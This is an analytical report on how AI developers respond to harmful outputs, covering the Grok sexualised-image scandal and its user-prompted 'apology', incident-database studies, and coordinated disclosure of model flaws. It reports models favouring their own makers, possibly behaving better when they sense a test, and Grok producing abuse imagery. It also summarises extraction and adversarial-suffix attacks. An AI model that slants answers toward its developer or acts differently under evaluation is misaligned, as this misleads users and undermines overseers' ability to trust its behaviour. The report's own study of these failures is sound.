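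Wang and Laufer advise a company worried about spillover from another company's technical failure to emphasise that the problem is unique to the other company and explain how its own technology differs. For language models, the claim of uniqueness will often be false because they learn in similar ways. If a competitor's model invents citations, a developer has good reason to check its own model for the same fault. A developer that distances itself before checking might protect its reputation while leaving its users exposed to that fault.

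Spillover also gives a developer less reason to pay for preventing failures, because other companies suffer part of the damage. This is an argument for shared standards, but its strength depends on the size of the spillover, which these sources don't establish.

### Can a successful apology increase harm?

It makes sense that these researchers measure reputation, since the theory is meant to protect it. *New insights into crisis communication from an “inside” emic perspective during COVID-19* notes that Coombs's strategies focus on avoiding blame and the reputational damage it causes. In *From Messaging to Behavioral Strategy*, Chon, Kim and Tam (2022) similarly write that existing theories help organisations buffer themselves from a crisis. Their own principles, based on relationships and action, focus on the people who suffer its consequences. Popchanovska and colleagues, who classify responses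 to AI incidents, also separate measures that control a risk from posturing and from disputing the charge.

Choi's experiment measured how people react to a promise. Participants could not check whether Hexxa really stopped using its tool, so the company would have received the same ratings if it had published the same apology and gone on rejecting women.

An apology can make things worse if it restores trust in a system that still has the fault. In the earlier example, a pharmacy chatbot's wrong answer about warfarin injures 200 of its 10,000 readers when 80% of them believe it. If a scandal cuts belief to 40%, the answer will injure about 100 of the next 10,000 readers. If the company's apology then restores belief to 80%, but the company doesn't repair the chatbot, the answer will injure 200 of the 10,000 readers after that.

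| Situation | Share who believe the answer | Expected injuries per 10,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 80% | 200 |
| After the scandal | 40% | 100 |
| After a successful apology, no repair | 80% | 200 |
| After a blunt statement and a repair that prevents 90% of the wrong answers | 40% | 10 |

These numbers are invented, and for the last row we assume that the repair leaves 1,000 of the 10,000 people with the wrong answer. The apology would rank above the blunt statement in a study of reputation, even though the apology leads to 20 times as many injuries.

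Companies often apologise and repair the system together, and publicly accepting responsibility may make it harder for them to neglect the repair. That would be a good reason to prefer apologies, but none of these experiments followed a company long enough to test it. xAI's apology in July 2025 gives some reason for doubt, since Grok was producing Holocaust denial by November.

The experiments are also weak evidence about reputation. Hexxa's apology left it with a better reputation than it had before anyone heard about the biased tool (5.02 against 4.02). This is more likely because people had almost no opinion of Hexxa beforehand, so one generous statement made a big difference, than because companies benefit from being caught. Most people already have an opinion of Google or Microsoft, and a single post would probably change it less.

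Participants also only stated their intentions. Saying that they would recommend a company that doesn't exist had no consequences for them, and the typical participant finished Choi's whole survey in a little over seven minutes. Nobody had to decide whether to cancel a subscription or trust another medical answer. Few of the experiments concern language models. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) is an exception, but its 162 participants judged a chatbot's apologies for its own mistakes rather than a developer's.

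Following actual users after a failure would provide more realistic evidence. A developer could record how many people left, how many came back after its statement, and whether they checked the model's answers more carefully than before. It should want users to keep checking carefully until it has repaired the model, even if that means they go on distrusting it for a while.

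## Can a chatbot apologise for its developer?

The experiments on company apologies assume that a company wrote the statement. In January 2026 several news organisations reported an apology for sexualised images of children. A user of X had asked Grok to produce the apology, and nobody at Grok's developer had written it.

### The images

xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes. People began replying to women's photographs on X and telling Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Most image generators show the picture only to the person who asked for it, but Grok posted it as a public reply, where the woman and everyone else in the thread could see it.

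*Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, collects examples of Grok's harmful outputs. One user asked for an image of two young girls in underwear, and Grok produced it. Samantha Smith, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse, tested Grok with a photograph from her First Communion, and Grok altered it.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* cites Wired's finding that in under five minutes Grok posted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed. At that pace it would have posted about 26,000 a day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 23,000 or more sexual images of children alone. Both numbers are rough, but the failure clearly wasn't rare or hard to trigger.

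xAI had also had a warning. In August 2025 Jess Weatherbed of The Verge tried Grok's new "spicy" setting and got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time, without asking for nudity. Virginia alleges that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a note that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Vergnolle cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

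### xAI's response

When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." X's Safety account did post a statement at the start of January, warning of consequences for anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). That statement came from the company itself, but it put the blame on users.

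Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Under this pressure, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying users, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". X then announced measures against explicit edits. Ofcom, the British media regulator, called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

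The new limits do not seem to have worked well. Virginia alleges that X's announcements were misleading because people could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images after users said the people in them did not consent.

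xAI has kept to its position that users are to blame. In July it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of children, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI on the opposite theory (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In November the company, which had by then renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, called such images "abhorrent" and said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It did not accept any fault in the tool's design.

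### What regulators have done

By early December 2026 neither of the two main European investigations had reached a decision. Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In this case, Ofcom can therefore punish the social network that spread the images but not the developer of the model that made them.

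In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Union's investigation also concerns X. The European Commission announced on 26 January that it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act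 ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and the renamed xAI under consumer protection law on 23 November. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, and a trial would have to establish how many there were.

### Where the apology came from

An X user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The output expressed deep regret for the image of the two girls, put their ages at 12 to 16, called the event "a failure in safeguards" and added that xAI was reviewing the matter.

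Someone else then asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology". Its reply dismissed the image as "just pixels" and ended with "Deal with it." Others had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from Star Wars. The original apology is no better evidence of xAI's position than the defiant reply.

People who apologise publicly usually promise to look into what happened, so Grok could have written the sentence about a review whether or not xAI had started one.

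### The headlines

Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Reuters began its headline with "Grok says", but later changed it and added more reporting. CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, but Engadget put the word "apology" in quotation marks.

The Present Age objected that such headlines made readers think someone at xAI had found the problem and was dealing with it. Techdirt saw no evidence that xAI believed anything had gone wrong, and noted that Grok was still producing the images five days later. A woman who read that a fix was under way might reasonably have left her photographs up. The Present Age suggested that the headline should have been the company's response, "Legacy Media Lies". This seems right, since the automatic reply at least came from the company, where someone had presumably chosen the words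 and set them to go out.

The article is not quite right that the automatic reply was the only corporate communication, because X had also posted its warning to users. But that warning contained no apology or promise to fix anything, so it would not have justified the headlines either.

The critics' conclusion doesn't depend on Grok's lack of sentience, though both stress it. If a junior xAI employee had written the same note at a stranger's request, without consulting anybody, it still wouldn't be xAI's apology, even though the employee is conscious. The employee would have had no authority to speak for the company, wouldn't have known whether xAI was reviewing anything, and couldn't have switched off the feature.

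In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline to what its chatbot had told a customer, and someone harmed by relying on the fix Grok promised might likewise have a claim against xAI. But a company can be liable for the damage done by its chatbot's false statements without those statements being evidence of what the company thinks or plans, so the ruling does not turn Grok's apology into an apology from xAI. By blaming the chatbot, the headlines came close to accepting Air Canada's failed argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

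### What an apology requires

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems and lists 12 components of a human apology. In its example, a waiter spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at his phone. In a full apology, he says sorry, accepts the blame, explains that he was distracted, offers to replace the book and promises to put the phone away. Actually replacing the book and putting the phone away is a further component, called demonstration. Most real apologies have only some of the 12.

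The table applies six of the components to Grok's note.

| Component | In Grok's note | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the wrong | Described one image | A model can write it, but a person has to check the facts |
| Accepting responsibility | Took the blame in Grok's name | The company |
| Explaining the cause | Only "a failure in safeguards" | Staff who can examine the system |
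| Promising reform | Mentioned a review by xAI | The company |
| Offering repair | Nothing | The company, for example by removing the images |
| Demonstration | Grok went on producing similar images | The company |

The note looked convincing because a model can write the words for every row, but the model can't provide most of what those words refer to.

Harland and colleagues also require that whoever apologises is a suitable party to blame. On their account, that party must have caused the harm and must understand and control its own actions. Grok helped cause the harm by generating the image, but people at xAI decided which requests it would refuse and that it would post the results in public. Harland and colleagues think an AI system could qualify if it could identify its fault, explain it and change its later behaviour. Even then, the system would be apologising for its own part, and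 xAI would still have to answer for releasing it.

*Who's Sorry Now*, the 2025 study of chatbot apologies, draws on a similar list by the philosopher Nick Smith. His ideal apology comes from someone with the standing to accept blame and reaches the victim. Grok's note opened with "Dear Community", went to the stranger who had requested it, and offered nothing to the girls or their families.

### Correcting a mistake in a chat

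Chatbots often apologise to users, and this is mostly harmless. If a user points out that a reference doesn't exist and the chatbot replies, "Sorry, here is a real one," the user has what matters, provided the new reference is real. The apology reaches the person who was wronged, and the model can correct the error itself.

*Who's Sorry Now* tested which kind of apology people prefer from a chatbot. Participants watched a fictional user, Alice, catch a chatbot making one of three mistakes. It suggested nursing or teaching when she was interested in engineering, invented a citation, or gave the wrong time for a reservation. Participants then chose between two apologies at a time. The rote apology was little more than "sorry", the empathic one focused on Alice's feelings, and the explanatory one described how the mistake had happened. Each came with the same successful correction.

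People generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they favoured the empathic one for the biased career advice and had no clear preference when the error was the invented citation. Because every option included both an apology and a correction, the study can't show whether the apology added anything to the correction.

The preference for explanations is also a little worrying. The researchers wrote the explanations used in the study, but in ordinary use the model generates them. It usually has no record of why it produced an earlier answer, so its explanation may be another hallucination. A promise not to repeat the mistake is similarly doubtful, because most chatbots don't learn from their users between releases.

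For a small mistake, a short apology and a correct answer are enough. The chatbot should explain the cause only where it can point to something the user can check, such as a misread date in the conversation.

### Are models fair to their own makers?

People also ask chatbots what to think of a company's failures. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models go easier on the companies that made them. They registered their hypotheses and methods before running the main experiment, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering or alarming result afterwards.

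The researchers tested three models from each of seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. Most of the stories came from The New York Times and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, between April 2024 and April 2026. The researchers used 25 prompt templates to ask the models questions such as whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness, without being told which model had written it.

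A simple average would be misleading, because some models are more favourable about every company and some companies have worse scandals. Finke and Casper therefore estimated how much more favourable a company's models were about that company, after allowing for differences between models, stories, prompts and judges. In an invented example, company A's models average 3.2 on stories about A and 3.0 on other stories, while other companies' models average 2.8 and 3.0. A's models score 0.2 points higher on stories about A than on other stories, and the other models score 0.2 points lower, so the extra favour is 0.4 points. Dividing this by the four points between 1 and 5 gives a partiality of 0.1. A partiality of 1 would mean that a model was as favourable as possible about its own maker and as unfavourable as possible about everyone else.

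| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001 for each), and the other three are consistent with no partiality. xAI's figure is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's is about 0.14. A difference of 0.14 would be hard to notice in a single conversation, but it repeats across millions of them.

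One of the more extreme answers came from Grok 4.3, which was given a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. When asked how a user should change their dealings with xAI, it recommended no change and praised the company's "transparency and speed of response". Finke and Casper chose such examples for being unusually favourable, so they are not typical.

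The experiment can't show why the partiality exists. A company might train its models to protect its reputation deliberately, or by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also suggest that a model might develop the tendency by itself, though they have no direct evidence for this. They point out that Anthropic, in its published principles for Claude, asks it to be even-handed on political subjects but also to be cautious about actions that could harm Anthropic's reputation. That could make Claude partial without anyone intending it.

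For all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model tested was the least partial. This may be real progress or coincidence, or newer models may behave better because they can detect when they are being tested. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models raised the possibility of a test, usually because the story was too recent for them to know about.

There were relatively few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the results for these two companies may not carry over to other stories. The scores also measure how favourable an answer was, not whether it was accurate. A model that defends its maker against an unfair story could be right, but readers can't tell a justified defence from a biased one without checking other sources, so that possibility is a poor reason to trust the model.

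### What the developer should do

A developer should name a person who has authority over the system and will answer for it. In January 2026 an xAI executive could have said that Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children, and that the company had switched off edits to photographs of real people. The executive could also have told victims how to get images removed and said when the company would publish more. Reporters could then have asked the executive follow-up questions.

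A chatbot should never speak for its developer. When a user asks about an incident, the chatbot should link to the company's statement, make clear that its own answer is not a company statement, and disclose that the company built it. Finke and Casper suggest training models to disclose this conflict of interest. The chatbot should still discuss the incident and cite independent reporting, because refusing to discuss its developer's failures would also protect the company.

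These instructions won't always work, and somebody will eventually get a chatbot to write another apology that sounds heartfelt. If news organisations attribute it to the company, the named person should correct them the same day. Staff can use a model to help draft the company's real statement, as long as the named person checks every claim and signs it.

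## What do developers do in most cases?

The companies behind the famous cases of Tay, Galactica and Grok all responded publicly, though xAI's first reply to reporters was an automated insult. Incident databases give a better picture of typical cases. The responsible party made a public statement in about half of the incidents that researchers have examined. Few paid compensation, and fewer shut the system down permanently.

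Most of the evidence comes from three studies. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database. Popchanovska and colleagues combined both sources with the OECD's monitor of news reports.

| Study | What it counted | What it treated as a response |
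|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 incidents from before December 2024 | Any statement or action, by anyone |
| Richards and colleagues | 962 incidents with 4,743 news reports, as of March 2025 | An official public statement by the developer or deployer |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 9,705 entries, with one news article for each | Any action in the article, by anyone |

### Many statements, few remedies

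Xiao and colleagues sorted responses by four goals. Acknowledgment makes the harm visible, and attribution establishes who was responsible. Remedy punishes those responsible or compensates the victims, and reform changes systems or rules to prevent a repeat. They found acknowledgment in 54% of incidents, attribution in 47%, reform in 28% and remedy in 15%. One incident can count towards several goals.

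Three researchers read all the entries and drew up a list of ten actions from a sample of 200. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then checked every incident's summary and linked articles for these actions. In the table, "AI company" means any firm that developed, deployed or sold the system.

| Goal | Action | Share of incidents | Share where an AI company did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Statement by the party responsible | 51% | 46% |
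| Acknowledgment | Public outcry | 9% | 0% |
| Attribution | Investigation | 34% | 7% |
| Attribution | Lawsuit | 17% | 1% |
| Remedy | Fine, prosecution, dismissal or other punishment | 11% | 1% |
| Remedy | Compensation | 6% | 5% |
| Reform | Removal of content or product recall | 11% | 9% |
| Reform | Change to the system's design | 11% | 10% |
| Reform | New law or policy | 7% | 3% |
| Reform | Permanent shutdown of a product or feature | 4% | 4% |

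(The paper's text discusses removals under remedy, but reform can reach 28% only if it includes them, since the other three reform actions add up to 22% at most.)

The labels for the goals cover more than their names suggest. Acknowledgment includes any public statement by the responsible party, even a denial. Tesla's release of a crashed car's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault also counted. The 51% is therefore the share of incidents in which a responsible party spoke publicly, whether or not it admitted anything. Remedy includes punishment, which made up most of it, and regulators or other government bodies were involved in 101 of those 114 cases. Only compensation, in 65 incidents, went to the people harmed.

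Companies issued statements more than four times as often as they changed a system's design. Xiao and colleagues conclude that companies are more likely to manage how people see them than to correct the problem. That may be true, but design changes may be undercounted, because reporters routinely ask companies for a statement and print it, while an engineer can correct a fault without telling anyone.

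The percentages can also make the overall response look weaker than it was. When the researchers read the entries themselves, they found some tangible result in 671 of the 1,060 incidents (63%). That count covers results from regulators as well as companies, and includes investigations that had consequences.

When checked against human coders, the software was right 87% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on compensation, where the check covered just 20 incidents. The true number of compensated cases could be noticeably higher or lower than 65, but the error would have to be very large for compensation to be as common as public statements.

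### Official explanations

The AI Incident Database began recording responses to incidents in the hope that companies would explain their failures. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, took the idea from computer security, where the parties to an attack share what they learned so others can protect themselves.

It has not worked well so far. By March 2025 the editors had tagged 163 news reports, attached to 48 incidents, as responses. Richards and colleagues found that only five of these reports met the definition in the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, which requires an official public response from whoever is allegedly responsible. (They give the total as 64 in one place and 163 in another, but 163 must be right because they also say that 97% of the tagged reports failed the definition.) Five reports can cover at most five of the 962 incidents,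 or 0.5%.

Many of the other tagged reports described what victims, parents or legislators had done. Some quoted companies answering journalists' questions, often by blaming somebody else. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis had made far more errors than its developer advertised, and the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust it themselves.

The official responses included Microsoft's post about Tay, a report from the operator of a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre, and a Google statement about Gemini's pictures of people. Richards and colleagues say that the companies promised to learn but did not say what they were learning or would do differently. This is a little unfair to Google, since the statement they describe is a short post on X, and Prabhakar Raghavan explained the cause in a longer post two days later.

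The count of five is also probably too low. The editors started tagging responses only in 2023, and they rely on someone to submit the company's statement. OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o, xAI's on Grok and Anthropic's on Claude Code all appeared after March 2025. Developers of language models may now explain themselves more often than this study suggests, although nobody seems to have repeated the count.

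### Are identifiable companies more likely to answer?

Richards and colleagues found no sign that a company responds more often when it is known to have both built and run the system. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tags include reactions from people other than the company. In 29% of the incidents with responses, nobody knew who the developer or deployer was, so no company could have answered. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the tagged responses came from victims, schools and politicians.

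Leaving out the incidents with an unknown developer and deployer removes most of the difference. Among the remaining incidents, the same organisation was both developer and deployer in about 47% of those with responses (16 of 34) and about 50% of the total. So the data don't show that identifiable companies respond more or less often than others.

Richards and colleagues also suggest that outside pressure affects how developers respond. Among the incidents that drew a response, seven harmed users and involved a system built and run by a single organisation. In three of these, authorities held the company to account, partly under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial. Seven incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is plausible.

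### Investigations and denials

Popchanovska and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read one article for each of their 9,705 entries and list the actions taken after the incident. It found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error lost nine more. For each of the remaining 6,893, the model chose up to five labels from a list of 32. The most common label was investigation, which it gave to 43% of these entries from the AI Incident Database, 33% from AIAAIC and 30% from the OECD's monitor.

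Developers did not necessarily conduct these investigations. The model was given the names of the labels without their definitions, so it could give the same label to a police inquiry and a company's internal review. Xiao and colleagues recorded who investigated, and companies took part in only 72 of their 357 cases, while regulators and other government bodies took part in 220. A company can also announce an investigation and keep the results to itself. The design firm Figma started an internal review of an AI feature suspected of copying other designs, but never fully disclosed what it found.

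Denial appeared in only 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified entries, less than Coombs's theory might suggest, since it includes denial among its main strategies. But the label applies mainly when a company publicly rejects responsibility, disputes the harm or refuses to act, and the researchers' rules count fighting a lawsuit as litigation. The instructions to GPT-5-mini also asked for "mitigation and corrective actions", so it may have skipped some denials. In a check of 300 entries, it labelled 25 as denial and one human annotator labelled 32, but both applied the label to only 15 of the same entries.

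### Silence

Silence and delay belong in the same category as denial, but they are much harder to count. A newspaper can report a denial, but it has little reason to publish an article just to say that a company still hasn't answered. If no journalist asked, there may be no refusal to report. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore expect their figure for the whole category to be too low.

The 2,803 entries without a listed action also can't be used as a count of silent companies, because GPT-5-mini listed no action when an article did not describe an AI incident at all. Entries without a listed action made up 5% of those from the AI Incident Database and 35% of those from the OECD's monitor, a difference that probably reflects how the two collect articles more than how companies behave. The study also used only one article per entry, so it would miss any response that came after that article.

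### Announced and completed actions

News reports often describe what a company says it will do, and Popchanovska and colleagues labelled promises in the same way as completed actions. But companies may not keep their promises. For example, after readers found errors in AI-written articles on the technology news site CNET, the company told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to generate articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

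Some labels describe the wrong company's action. For example, the entry on the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer was labeled as restricting a system, but the restriction reported in the article was Apple's suspension of its news summaries in Britain.

### Why the figures differ

The studies report 51% for statements, at most 0.5% for official responses and about 4% for denials, and these figures can all be right because the studies counted different things. Xiao and colleagues counted anything the responsible party said in public, including a reply to a reporter. Richards and colleagues counted only official statements the company had volunteered. Popchanovska and colleagues looked for particular kinds of action and calculated their percentages only from entries that had at least one. Including the other entries would lower investigation from about 33% overall to 23%, and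 denial from about 4% to 3%.

They also left duplicates in. The Air Canada case appears in all three databases, so they count it three times, while Xiao and colleagues count it once.

The definition of a response has also changed since then. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) now defines it as a concrete action to investigate, correct, compensate for, regulate, litigate or otherwise address an incident. This would include a regulator's fine but might exclude a bare statement of regret. Anyone who repeated the work of Richards and colleagues under this definition could find many more responses even if no company had changed its behaviour.

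In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in those filings. In another 23 cases (about 1%), the company revised its description of its risks in a way that referred to the incident's technology, product or harm. Companies have to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor, so leaving out a chatbot's bad answer is usually lawful. The study also excludes private firms such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Still, it supports the finding that companies rarely volunteer a formal account of incidents.

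### What the databases leave out

An event gets into a database only if someone detects the harm, recognises that AI was involved and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these stages and gives two contrasting examples. An American chatbot's shocking output passes through them easily if it goes viral and draws a public statement from the developer. A credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language is much less likely to be recorded.

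This probably makes companies look more responsive than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 bad outputs reach the public and developers respond to 100 of them. If a database records half of the cases with a response and 5% of the others, it will contain 50 cases with a response and 45 without. A researcher would find a response in 53% of the recorded cases, although the true rate was 10%.

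The databases also omit many embarrassing outputs because, under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually not an incident, and neither is a hallucination that stays inside a test. They therefore provide little evidence of how developers treat the small errors that make up most of a chatbot's failures.

Trends over time are also unreliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database receives more reports when AI attracts more attention, but that individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the growth in unreported incidents is probably the larger effect.

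### What can be inferred about language models?

None of the three studies reports frequencies for language models alone. Their databases also cover Tesla crashes, police facial recognition and deepfake scams, and a company's options depend on the type of incident. A car recall is hard to hide, for instance, whereas a chatbot's developer can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon without telling anyone. The 11% figure for design changes is therefore probably too low for chatbots.

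In general, developers probably publish statements more often than they compensate users. A developer can publish one statement for everybody, but to compensate users it has to know whom a bad answer harmed and by how much, and often it doesn't.

Some evidence also suggests that a developer is less likely to respond when someone else deployed its model publicly. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies where other businesses had deployed their language models. One example was *Nothing, Forever*, an AI-written sitcom that the streaming site Twitch suspended over a transphobic scene. Their appendix does list Microsoft's posts about Bing, which ran on OpenAI's model, but Microsoft is not a typical customer. Popchanovska and colleagues traced three court cases over citations invented by AI, and the articles reported penalties for the lawyers or their firms but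 no response from any chatbot's developer.

Developers did respond in some of the cases where they ran the chatbot themselves. After the mistake in the Bard advertisement, Google announced a programme of outside testers. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI said it was working to strengthen protections for teenagers and make emergency services easier to reach. Popchanovska and colleagues chose these cases for their impact, so we can't tell from them how often developers respond to less serious failures.

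### Did the responses work?

None of the three studies measured whether a response reduced harm or prevented a repeat. Popchanovska and colleagues say this and suggest that future work could compare responses with how often similar incidents recur.

Such a comparison would be difficult with these databases because, as in Prahl and Goh's comparison of 23 failures, the effect of each response would be hard to separate from the seriousness of the failure. A fault can also seem to disappear because reporters have lost interest in it. Developers can check much more reliably whether a repair worked, since they can run the same prompts before and after it and publish both failure rates.

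## Who should be told about a harmful output, and when?

A developer can fix only the faults it knows about. It often learns of them from outsiders, who have to decide whether to tell the developer or the public first. The developer may then have to inform the authorities, and it should sometimes warn the people who received the harmful output.

### Post it or report it?

Posting a screenshot warns other users at once and pressures the company. But it also shows people how to get the same output, and the screenshot often lacks the details engineers need to reproduce the fault. A private report avoids both problems, though the company may ignore it. Robby Starbuck says Google's systems kept making false accusations about him after Google's legal department had received two letters.

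Who should be told, and when, should depend mostly on who would use the information. Nobody could do much harm with the news that Google recommended glue on pizza, so it was reasonable to post it publicly. A prompt that reliably gets working instructions for a chemical weapon should be reported privately to the developer. In January 2026 many people already knew how to make Grok undress women in photographs, so secrecy would have protected nobody, and women who heard about it could at least take their pictures down.

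### The 90-day custom

Computer security researchers have a standard procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, the company repairs the flaw, and both publish the details on an agreed date. If the company misses the deadline, the finder usually publishes anyway. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could leave its customers exposed for years by promising a repair that it never finished.

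Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) followed this procedure with ChatGPT, as described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually stopped repeating it and began printing passages from its training text, some of which contained real people's contact details. They reported this to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

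### Why model flaws fit badly

A software company can usually repair a flaw by changing some code. OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word forever, but the model would still have memorised the text, and a different prompt might make the model output it. Many model flaws may therefore still lack a real repair after 90 days. The finder then has to choose between publishing details that help attackers and leaving users uninformed. A fair compromise is to publish the type of flaw and how often it occurs, but withhold the prompts that work.

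Several models may also share a flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) generated strings of odd-looking text that made small public models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and a few on Anthropic's Claude. Someone who finds a flaw in one model may not know which other companies to tell, and a company that announces a repair may reveal the flaw in other companies' models.

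The flaw is also harder to reproduce, because the same prompt can give a different output each time. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts as well as the number of failures.

### A proposal for AI flaw reports

More than 30 researchers in AI, security and law have proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) recommend these changes:

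- Testers would follow agreed rules and fill in a standard report. It would cover the system and version, how to reproduce the flaw, which of the developer's policies it breaks, how common and serious it might be, and whom it could affect.
- Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to sue or suspend testers who follow the rules.
- A shared centre would pass each report to every company whose systems might have the same flaw.

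Testers need legal protection because companies' terms of use often forbid what testing involves. When OpenAI accused the New York Times of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT, part of its complaint was that the prompts had broken its terms. An independent researcher without a newspaper's lawyers might well decide not to risk it. A developer's promise not to take legal action would help, though it can't stop a prosecutor or a different company from doing so.

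A shared centre would hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which would make it an attractive target for hackers. It still seems better than expecting each tester to find the right person at a dozen companies.

Several developers already pay for reports, but mostly for a narrower range of flaws. OpenAI opened a bounty programme in April 2023 that excluded reports about the content of its models' answers unless they revealed a security flaw. In 2025 it separately offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that could defeat its safeguards on biological and chemical questions. Anthropic began a similar programme in August 2024, with rewards of up to $15,000. Google's AI programme, launched in October 2025, pays up to $30,000 but directs complaints about content to the feedback buttons in its products. Microsoft pays for reports of security flaws in its Copilot chatbot.

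None of these programmes was set up to handle ordinary false answers, which are the most common problem. Someone who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about warfarin will probably have to report it through a thumbs-down button, without knowing whether anyone will read the comment.

### What developers must tell the authorities

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois has a similar framework. It presents California's law, SB 53, as a way out of a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait. Companies' reports are supposed to give legislators the evidence they lack.

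| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophe; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if the danger is imminent | In force |
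| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | In force |
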